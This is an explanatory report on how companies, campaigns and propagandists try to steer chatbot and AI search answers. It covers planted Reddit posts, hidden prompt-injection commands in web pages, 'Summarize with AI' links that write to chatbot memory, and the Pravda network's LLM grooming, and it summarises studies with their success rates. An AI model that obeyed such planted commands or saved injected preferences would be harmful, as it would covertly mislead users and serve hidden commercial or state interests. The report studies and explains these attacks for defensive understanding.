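In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy (PPC Land, *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers*, 2026). Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for unapproved uses. The moderators wrote that companies were "using us" to get into chatbot answers (Koebler, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, 2026). Worries about the products' safety and sourcing also contributed to the decision (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*).

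One of the moderators told 404 Media about a post in which a seemingly ordinary user asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from a peptide-tracking app. After the post received comments, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because readers kept asking for it. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. A chatbot that retrieved the thread would have found what looked like a patient's question and a helpful answer.

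After learning of such moderation changes, the Cornell researchers tested the same kind of subject. They took 460 questions from Reddit communities about peptides and other compounds with little formal evidence behind them, and simulated comments promoting a fictional compound. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10% of all questions, and 46.5% of those where it retrieved the planted text).

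Mentioning the fake compound is weaker than recommending it, but a mention is still worrying when the reader is deciding what to inject. In one report, Co-STORM wrote that some users had switched to the compound for better results. Low exposure limited the damage. In the main test, questions about ordinary muscle and weight-loss supplements produced almost no exposure, perhaps because health authorities have written plenty about them. The danger seems greater for obscure compounds, which people may discuss only on a forum.

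### What the Cornell study leaves open about commercial products

The Cornell researchers couldn't run the full attack on two commercial research agents, OpenAI Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research. Both retrieve pages on the companies' own servers, where outsiders can't alter the results. Testing it there would have required posting false text on the live web, which the researchers considered unethical.

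User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini's research agent but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's, or three citations in 176 reports. Gemini's agent also cited the same pages repeatedly, including one video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited for 19 different questions. OpenAI's agent looks much less exposed to planted text, although it may read forum pages that it doesn't cite. The comparison covers only research agents, and ordinary ChatGPT answers may draw on different sources.

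AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of r/poison, a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that tries to feed false information to AI systems, once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Invented posts can therefore end up in a commercial product's answers, but a single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

### Why an invented concept spread and an opinion didn't

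In April 2026, Liu and colleagues posted 27 articles on the live web, one about each of three subjects on each of nine platforms. The subjects were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers chose subjects they judged harmless and deleted the posts afterwards. Each article contained made-up names and numbers that they could look for in chatbots' later answers.

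Within seven days, eight of the ten chatbots had cited an article about the invented concept, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. Only three cited the articles about programmers, and only three cited those about the keyboard. Once a chatbot had started citing the articles on a subject, it did so in the following shares of answers:

| Subject | Cited an article | Repeated a made-up detail |
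|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion about programmers | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 36.4% | 4.7% |

A citation doesn't prove that the page changed the answer. Perplexity cited the articles about the invented concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation, but never repeated any of their made-up details.

The likeliest explanation for the difference is that the invented concept, like Germain's hot-dog contest, had no other web pages competing with the planted text. Thousands of people have written about AI and programmers. The keyboard was also new to the web, but a question about which keyboard to buy can bring up real keyboards too. Liu and colleagues favour a similar explanation but warn that their test can't isolate the cause, because the three subjects differed in several ways, including the type of question.

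Liu and colleagues later tested ten more invented subjects, with only three posts for each, and at least one chatbot cited the posts for nine of them. Across 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post and 29% repeated a made-up detail. Posts about products can work too, since three chatbots cited those about an invented smart door latch and four cited those about an invented toy. No chatbot cited the posts about an invented storage box, apparently because the chatbots misread its name. Southern (2026) wrote in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that other topics "mostly didn't land", which is fair for the opinion and the keyboard but not for these ten subjects.

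None of this shows that the agency could get ErgoChair into the answer to a question as contested as Alice's, which doesn't name the company. The Cornell agents did name invented products in answers to general questions, but only because the researchers had placed the text on pages the agents were already retrieving.

### Where the text appears and how long it lasts

The choice of site mattered a lot in the live tests. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of similar articles about five little-known travel destinations, and put one article from each pair on a site that chatbots often cite and the other on a site that they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first in all five pairs. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any chatbot picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. This isn't a firm rule,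 since Germain's hot-dog article succeeded on his personal website.

Posting on sites that chatbots often cite can be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. The researchers made only one purchase, which is too few to estimate how often vendors succeed.

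Forums can also remove planted text. Otterly, which sells software for tracking how often chatbots mention a brand, built four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment and added artificial engagement to them. Reddit removed all four for content manipulation, along with 240 posts that had received 474 AI citations, as Tousseyn (2026) admits in *Reddit GEO in 2026* on the company's blog. Reddit claims its own AI catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*. It is hard to judge how much protection this gives without knowing how many posts it misses.

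Votes may also make new comments less likely to be cited. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reddit's own AI search favoured formal comments with many upvotes. The audit didn't cover ChatGPT or Gemini, but if they chose comments in the same way, a newly planted one would first have to become popular, or its author would have to buy votes.

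Chatbots can keep citing a post after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 articles after eleven days, but Doubao kept citing the ones about the invented concept until the experiment ended four days later, possibly from stored copies. Moderators can also miss false texts. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade. A single sentence recommending a chair is much harder to spot, because real customers write such sentences every day.

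## Instructions hidden in web pages, links and chatbot memory

The planted pages and comments described so far mostly work by giving a chatbot reasons to recommend something. Prompt injection gives it a command instead.

### Why a model can take a page for an order

A model receives a retrieved web page in the same stream of text as its instructions. The software can label the page as outside material, but the label is also text, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) attribute models' vulnerability to hidden instructions to this design, which has no reliable way to keep instructions and data apart.

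Training chatbots to follow instructions may make them more vulnerable to instructions hidden in web pages. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this training makes a model sensitive to anything that resembles a user's instruction, wherever it appears. Deleting every command from a page would be a poor remedy, because recipes and assembly guides consist largely of commands, and a user may want the chatbot to explain them.

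### The first demonstrations

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested live products, including Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on a website they controlled. Some pages contained commands to the model. Such commands can be made invisible to human readers, for example by using white text at font size 1.

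Copilot could recommend several cameras in one answer. Without a command, it recommended an invented camera in 34.0% of answers and real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm in 57.9%. With a command, it recommended the invented camera in 59.4% of answers, slightly more often than the real ones. When two invented cameras competed, Copilot normally recommended both, but a command on one camera's page made it recommend that camera 2.5 times as often as the other.

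The command can also work from somebody else's page. In a test with invented newspapers, the researchers put it on an unrelated page among the search results. It worked in at most 25% of Copilot's answers, compared with 95–100% when it was on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page with the command, so a user who followed every link in the answer would not have found it.

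The invented pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers named their website in the questions. Their percentages therefore apply to pages that have already reached the model. In another test, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim when asked about the lab, even though the question didn't name the page. Like Germain's hot-dog article, the footnote had few other pages to compete with.

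Pfrommer and colleagues collected manufacturers' pages for real products in 50 categories, with eight brands in each, and gave a model all eight pages in random order. They scored each product by its place in the answer. With $n$ products, the $i$-th one mentioned gets $n-i+1$ points, so the first of eight gets 8 points and the last gets 1.

In each category, the researchers tried to promote the product with the lowest average score. A second language model wrote a command to go at the top of that product's page. The researchers' program tested several versions, kept the ones that scored best and had the model improve them. It repeated this until the product nearly always ranked first or the attempts ran out.

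On average, the product gained 3.4 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 on GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 on Meta's Llama 3 70B. Pfrommer and colleagues also divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{n-S_{\text{before}}}$$

On GPT-4 Turbo, commands on product pages gave products an average of 83% of the possible gain in score, the same as rising from 2 points to 7 when the maximum is 8. The model normally ranked products by brand name, and the content of the pages had little influence, yet the commands had a larger effect on it than on the older GPT-3.5.

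The researchers then took the commands written for GPT-4 Turbo and tried them on Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that can read web pages. They repeated each command 15 times in a copy of the page and gave Sonar the copy's address. The promoted products still gained 2.9 points on average.

### What changed with newer models and fuller tests

Adding a command to a page, like adding any other text, can push the page out of the top $k$. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods, including Pfrommer's and two versions of CORE, on a complete search system with Amazon product listings. About a fifth of the altered pages that had previously ranked tenth dropped out at the first search step. A stock command to ignore the task did worst, with only 59% of its pages surviving.

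The reranker in this system was also a language model, so its input included the commands too. When the researchers skipped the first search step, the stock command lifted a page from tenth place to about fourth. Methods that use a second model to refine the text, such as Pfrommer's, held up better when the search was included and remained effective, although their success rate fell by an average of 13.8% compared with tests that skipped it. Yin and colleagues used a single small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it was known to be vulnerable.

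The same command can have opposite effects on different models. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave seven models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and planted a command in one of the four documents about Edifier, a less familiar brand. Paeng measured how often each model put Edifier's earbuds in its top two.

| Model | No command | With the command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% |
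| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% |

The rate for the newer GPT-5.4 rose from 24% to 82% when Paeng planted the command and also tripled the document's length. On Opus, the command hurt Edifier more than losing a document did. When Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of another brand, Opus still put Edifier in its top two in 28% of trials.

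In a further test, Paeng had Opus check each document for commands before ranking the products. Opus found the command every time, and in 96% of trials it wrote that it would judge the products on their merits. Edifier made the top two in only 4% of trials.

This means a rival could sabotage Edifier by planting a clumsy command in a page about it, making the model less likely to recommend the brand. Paeng presents this as a technical possibility, since the experiment had no search step and covered one type of product. Persuasion without a command still worked on Sonnet. Emotional praise and an unfounded claim to be number one raised Edifier from 26% to 70%.

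Commands of this kind are still rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found commands to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 commands. Many were meant to disrupt AI systems or stop them from copying content. The 1,040 that promoted content or products came from only 35 hosts.

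The researchers also had 13 models summarise pages containing a sample of these commands. Closed models such as GPT followed the command in 0.6% of trials. Small models followed it in 8% of trials when given the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which text is hidden from human readers. These rates may not apply to product recommendations, because the sample included every type of command and the task was to summarise. The search for commands relied on known phrases, so it could have missed subtler ones.

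Google scanned the same archive and found businesses using planted commands to promote themselves, including an elaborate one that an automated SEO program had apparently written. It also reported that malicious commands, a category that excludes promotion, rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### A button that writes to memory

A command on a web page has to get through retrieval each time Alice asks a new question. One that reaches her chatbot's memory can influence later answers without any further search. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were attempting this with links, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". If ErgoChair did it, the steps would be as follows:

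1. ErgoChair adds a "Summarize with AI" button to an article on its website.
2. The button links to a chatbot, and the link's address contains a prompt that ErgoChair has written. Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok can all receive prompts this way.
3. Alice clicks the button, and the chatbot opens with the prompt already filled in. It asks for a summary, which Alice wants, and also asks the chatbot to remember ErgoChair as a trusted source on office chairs.
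4. If this works, the chatbot saves the request in its memory as though it were Alice's own preference.
5. Weeks later, Alice asks for the best office chair. The chatbot may add the saved note to the text it answers from, and the answer may then favour ErgoChair.

The model receives the prompt as Alice's own message, so it can follow the prompt even if it correctly ranks her instructions above the contents of web pages. The software around the model could in principle check prompts from links more strictly, because it can detect where they came from.

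Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor. Most of the published examples instruct the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source, but the most aggressive ones contained complete marketing copy for it to save.

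Ready-made tools make this easy. Microsoft traced the practice to products such as CiteMET, a free package of code for adding the buttons to a website. Search Engine Journal also names AI Share URL Creator, a web tool that generates the links. Sellers advertise such tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

It is clear that the companies meant to steer chatbots' answers and hid their attempts, but Microsoft counted only the attempts and did not measure how often they changed later answers. It gives no figures for how many people clicked or how often a chatbot saved the request, and says only that effectiveness varied between chatbots and over time. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider, are hypothetical.

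### From a saved memory to a changed answer

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step after the command reaches the chatbot, though they planted their commands in documents, not links. A false memory has to pass three stages to affect an answer:

$$\Pr[\text{effect}]=\Pr[\text{saved}]\times\Pr[\text{retrieved}\mid\text{saved}]\times\Pr[\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved}]$$

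The researchers added commands to 500 documents, such as news articles and legal filings, to make a model save a false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs. They then tested a sample of the false memories in new conversations, without the original document. The table gives the results for conversations on a related subject.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved, once saved | Used, once retrieved |
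|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three rates gives about 50%. The researchers' own combined estimates range from 41% to 74% across the models. In conversations on unrelated subjects, the system retrieved the false memory only 3–8% of the time. This low rate would matter little to ErgoChair, which needs the memory only when Alice asks about chairs.

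These results are probably close to a worst case, because the researchers used one language model to refine the commands and another to criticise them. A simpler method, a fake user review at the end of the document, made GPT-5.5 save the false memory in 4.2% of cases, DeepSeek in 79% and Claude in none. The prompts Microsoft found were simple too, but they reached the chatbot as the user's own message, so neither set of rates applies directly to them.

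Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that live products can save false memories but not how often a typical attack would work.

Chatbots are vulnerable partly because of how they decide what to remember. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), system prompts often tell the model to save "relevant or important information", which leaves the model to decide what qualifies. When a system condenses a long conversation, it may also treat outside text the same as the user's own words. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests of memory systems, found that planted memories had less effect when the system already stored a long history of ordinary conversations, because more entries competed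 for retrieval. Alice may therefore be more exposed if she has just started using the chatbot.

### Protections since the first reports

Microsoft changed Bing after Nestaas and colleagues reported their results to it in March 2024. Microsoft says Copilot filters known injection patterns, has measures to separate users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, but it gives no success rates from before and after the changes.

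Tests of other defences show large differences between models. When Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-5.5 not to save memories from outside documents, it still did so in 94.6% of cases. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding a strict reminder reduced this to 4.6%, but the same measure left GPT-5.4 at 69.6%. This defence would probably do little against the summary button, because that prompt arrives as the user's message, outside the marked text. Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

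Alice can hover over a button to see where it leads before clicking, and can check what her chatbot has saved, as Microsoft recommends. But a note calling ErgoChair a trusted source may look like something she told the chatbot herself, and it can stay in memory after ErgoChair removes the button.

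## Political campaigns and state propaganda in chatbot sources

When voters ask about a candidate for a minor office, a chatbot that finds little information can't tell them much. ErgoChair has a similar problem. During 2026, American campaigns began writing web pages for chatbots to use. Russian propagandists had started earlier and on a far larger scale.

### Candidates who write for chatbots

In June 2026, the Run for Something Action Fund, a progressive group that recruits young candidates, launched CampSight, a tool that shows candidates what chatbots tell voters about them. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, relied on a CampSight report. According to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), CampSight gave weak ratings to Lloyd's website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia,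 a reference site about American elections, and recommended posting threads on Reddit.

Lloyd published a page of questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. A chatbot had previously recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses, but it favoured Lloyd after the page appeared.

The answer did change, which most reports about campaigns and chatbots don't show. But this is weak evidence that Lloyd's edits caused the change, because chatbots' answers vary, and one answer before and one after could differ by chance. Asking twenty times before the edits and twenty times after would have been a much better test. The explanation is still plausible, because few people write about a state legislative primary, and Germain's hot-dog article showed how much a single page can influence chatbots' answers when no other pages compete with it.

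Reuters saw a presentation that Visigent, a firm in Austin, had written for the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to Massachusetts governor Maura Healey. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages for chatbots to read, producing videos and Reddit content, and paying for placements on sites that language models already cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep altering the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. GEO firms sell skincare brands the same cycle of publishing and checking. The campaign didn't reply to Reuters, and the presentation is only a proposal, which doesn't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

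In 2025, American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group, began publishing its opposition research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots can search easily. NOTUS, a news outlet that covers Washington, reported the attempt but no measured effect on chatbot answers. The group's president, Pat Dennis, told NOTUS, "Nobody has written that playbook yet."

Such attempts can fail. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* describes a test by a Democratic consultancy during the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. The consultants scored each candidate's website on how well it should perform in AI search. Republican Jack Ciattarelli's site scored 74, among the highest they reviewed. But when they asked Google's AI what he would do about healthcare, it cited none of his pages. Its sources included Planned Parenthood and the state's main union federation,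 both of which had endorsed his opponent, Mikie Sherrill. Sherrill's campaign site scored only 66, but about half of the citations in answers about her were to sources she controlled, including her official congressional website and her YouTube channel.

Specialists disagree about how much control candidates have. Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that it was "an immense amount". Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that the process is very difficult to control. Both could be right about different races. Lloyd had almost no other pages to displace, while Ciattarelli had to compete with years of material from well-known organisations.

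Edits to a source can reach chatbot answers quickly. Caucus AI, a company that tracks what chatbots tell voters about candidates, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. The test measured only how quickly the answer changed, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot came to favor any candidate.

It is unclear how many voters these efforts could reach. Caucus AI estimates that at least 16 million get election information from AI. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. That would be about 60 million people. The first figure is a minimum and the two measure different things, but the gap is too large for a campaign to plan confidently around either.

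Officials at AI companies told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation by anyone, including political actors. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality of analysis. This training may reduce slant in the model, but it does much less about slant in the sources. A perfectly even-handed model that finds a detailed page from Lloyd and nothing from Lakins will still have more information about Lloyd.

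### One candidate's page and a single answer

There is a good case for calling this ordinary campaigning when the page is accurate and carries the candidate's name, since candidates have long printed leaflets about themselves. Some of the new work also helps rivals. Marketplace describes a candidate for the board of a transit district near Denver who found that chatbots had trouble answering questions about the race. He got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race.

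Candidates also have a legitimate interest in publishing facts that correct chatbots' mistakes. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the British think tank Demos found errors in more than a third of chatbots' answers about the vote, The New York Times reports. Some chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals.

The opposing argument is that an ordinary search for a primary can show both candidates' websites on the same screen, while a chatbot combines its sources and may recommend one person. A voter who read only the recommendation would have been sent to Lakins before Lloyd's edits and to Lloyd afterwards, and might not have seen the other candidate's case. The combined answer can also hide what kind of source a claim came from. In one state, the consultants who tested the New Jersey websites saw an AI answer cite an opponent's campaign advertisement as a factual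 source on economic policy. The advertisement would have been easier to recognise in a list of links.

The list of links was not ideal either, though. Mike Gehrke, who wrote the *Campaigns & Elections* article, spent years moderating focus groups and recalls that people who did their "own research" often glanced at ten links and closed the browser without clicking any, even though the rival's website was available to them.

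The objection is therefore mainly to chatbots that pick a winner, and less to Lloyd's page. His questions and answers would just make one side of the comparison more complete if the chatbot set out both candidates' positions and credited each campaign. But if the chatbot repeated his account as its own judgment, that would be covert steering, as with ErgoChair's own page, even though Lloyd had signed all of it.

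Visigent's plan is harder to defend as a digital leaflet. Readers can tell whose page they are on when they read a policy page on Minogue's own site, but paid placements on respected sites and threads on Reddit are valuable partly because they look less like campaign material. Clear labels would help human readers, and advertising law may require some, but a chatbot can leave a label out when it summarises the page.

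### Who can write the pages behind a political answer

Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, measured how often political answers draw on pages that almost anyone could have written. They wrote 33 questions on subjects such as economic regulation and asked each one about five American and eight Japanese parties. They used three versions of the user's political profile and three models with web search, and collected 3,861 answers in May 2026.

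The researchers sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Low-barrier sources are platforms where users post freely and websites that people run themselves. News outlets and companies have a medium barrier, and universities and governments have a high one. The researchers counted the official sites of the party in question separately.

GPT-5 cited almost no low-barrier sources. They made up at most 0.1% of its citations in either the United States or Japan, compared with 12.9% and 17.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 relied mostly on the parties' own websites, which supplied 67.2% of its citations in the United States and 83.1% in Japan. Claude Sonnet 4 drew 59.3% of its US citations from the middle category. The user's political profile made almost no difference to which sources the chatbots cited.

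*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found a low-barrier share of 30.9% for Gemini's American answers in September 2025. Gemini may have become more selective since then, but the two versions used different questions and Gemini models, so the fall could have other causes.

In the 2026 data, low-barrier sources supported only 9.8% of the text in Gemini's Japanese answers, well below their share of the citations. The researchers didn't plant any content, so their figures show where an outsider could try to influence answers but don't measure how often that would work. Every question also named a party, and a voter who asks whom to support may get quite different sources.

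The 2026 study also concludes that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. When GPT-5 answered questions about the Republicans, 10.3% of its citations were to the party's own sites, compared with 86.8% for the American opposition parties. But party size may explain this difference just as well as being in power, because the opposition group combines the Democrats with the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party, three smaller parties that other people write much less about. The 2025 version of the study found that answers about both Democrats and Republicans relied heavily on other people's pages.

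Mochizuki and colleagues treat a party's own site as the safest source because outsiders can't easily alter it, but they acknowledge that parties may present only their good side. GPT-5's sourcing habits therefore guard well against a stranger's forum post but poorly against a party's flattering account of itself.

### The Pravda network and the shortage of other sources

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda with the help of AI. By May 2025 it was producing up to 23,000 articles a day, compared with about 6,000 in 2024, according to PULSE-Z, a European journalism project. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models, a practice researchers call *LLM grooming*. DFRLab also found the network's articles in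 Common Crawl, which many developers use for training data.

These articles could influence answers through training or retrieval. They appear in Common Crawl, so they could enter training data, but developers filter such archives before training, and finding an article in the archive doesn't show that it changed any answer.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The figure became famous, but it is hard to interpret because NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts. According to *Haversack of RAG*, a sharply critical blog post by flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a chatbot only had to agree with a falsehood in the question to be counted as repeating it. Critics also said NewsGuard had counted cautious answers as failures.

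Four researchers at Manchester and Bern tested the claim later that year and found a rate of 5%. Chatbots cited the network in 8% of answers, usually with a warning. Nearly all of these citations came when the question matched a story that only the network had published. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a *data void*, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

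The top-$k$ cutoff is consistent with this explanation. If only the Pravda network has covered an invented scandal, its pages can fill all $k$ places. When Reuters and several newspapers have also covered the subject, another thousand Pravda articles may never make the cutoff. The network's enormous output would then matter much less than its choice of subjects.

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In 128 answers from each model on contested claims, Claude repeated claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites 70% of the time and Mistral 71%. The researchers chose the subjects because other sources were scarce, so these rates don't show how chatbots answer ordinary questions about Ukraine.

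Scarce sources and deliberate manipulation can overlap as explanations. A propagandist who invents an event also creates a data void, because no honest reporter has written about something that didn't happen. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, about a plan called "Project 2026". Bloomberg reviewed 73 of the documents and reported plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks that search engines and AI systems would treat as reliable. The documents are strong evidence of intent, but they don't show that the sites changed any chatbot answers.

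Chatbots would need to block the network if the main problem were the volume of its content. If the main problem is instead a scarcity of other sources, a quickly published fact-check may do more good, because it gives the chatbot something else to retrieve.

### Leading questions and different ways of counting

Three other audits produced widely quoted figures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, published one in 2025, which Desmarais (2025) reported in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*. Demos published another in July 2026, which Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. NPR and NewsGuard collected answers for the third that same month, and it appears in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

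| | ISD | Demos | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 300 about Ukraine, in five languages | Prompts based on 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet, in three languages | 30 about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, in English |
| **Wording** | Neutral, biased or malicious | Built around the outlet's claims | Half neutral, half leading |
| **Tested** | Four chatbots | Five models, 3,000 answers | Six chatbots, 180 answers |
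| **What counted** | Citing a Russian state or pro-Kremlin source | Endorsing the claims, repeating them uncritically or treating them as legitimate debate | Anything short of a clear debunking |
| **Rate** | 18% | 16.6% | About 25% |

In the ISD study, how often chatbots cited pro-Kremlin sources depended heavily on how the questions were worded. According to Odessa Journal, these citations appeared in slightly over 10% of answers to neutral questions and roughly 25% of answers to malicious ones. The overall rate of 18% depends on the mix of questions the researchers chose, and would have been about half as high with only neutral questions. A citation also isn't an endorsement, since an answer can link to a Russian state outlet to say that it is wrong.

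After Russia shelled a historic monastery and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, NPR asked six chatbots, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" All six rejected the premise that Ukraine had done so. Leading questions like this are worth testing because people who have already seen a false story will ask about it this way. But they measure how well a chatbot corrects a misled user, and most people who ask about the war are not repeating a particular Kremlin story.

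Demos chose 50 especially obscure and lurid claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cited one of the articles as evidence that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also said that Demos had tested its raw model rather than its finished product.

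Besides the 16.6% of answers that could serve the propagandists, 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the foundation is under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The answers that omitted the sanctions deserve more attention than they have received in discussions of covert steering. They may not have endorsed anything, but they gave readers no warning about where the claims came from.

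In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the research, presents the foundation's web pages as built for machines to retrieve. His summary reports that 98% of the pages Demos checked allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence of intent because, as flyingpenguin points out, a standard WordPress plugin produces the setting automatically, and Demos's own announcement has it. So does The Jerusalem Post's page about the Minogue plan. The same critic objects that Demos never tested whether the claims came from web searches or from the models' training data. The answers contained 437 different links to the foundation's material, which suggests retrieval, but a comparison with search switched off would have been more convincing.

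NPR used the strictest scoring, counting an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, failed on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It wrongly attributed the story to the magazine Le Point and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Google disagreed with the method, saying many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and the questions were rare.

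NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, which the other two audits didn't do. It checked how often a chatbot's answer failed to challenge a false claim at all, and how often the only relevant links on a search engine's first page repeated the claim. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both, although Google's summaries debunked most of the claims. A chatbot that sometimes repeats propaganda can therefore still be a better place to start than a page of links.

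The largest tests now suggest that early alarm about chatbots spreading Kremlin propaganda was exaggerated. Greene and Shapiro (2026) thought earlier audits had relied on too few models and questions, so they built an automated system to test chatbots. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, they found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than those audits suggested. This was true of questions about the Kremlin's own stories and even more so of general questions about Ukraine. When answers did give the Kremlin's view, more than half also cast doubt on it.

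Chatbots may rarely cite state-linked sources on average but cite them often for some groups of users. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 4.0% of answers in Latvian, 9.8% in English and 34.6% in Russian. The rate didn't rise before the vote, so the researchers attribute the citations mainly to the way the assistants retrieve pages. Even without a last-minute propaganda campaign, voters who asked in Russian would therefore get answers citing these sources almost nine times as often as voters who asked in Latvian.

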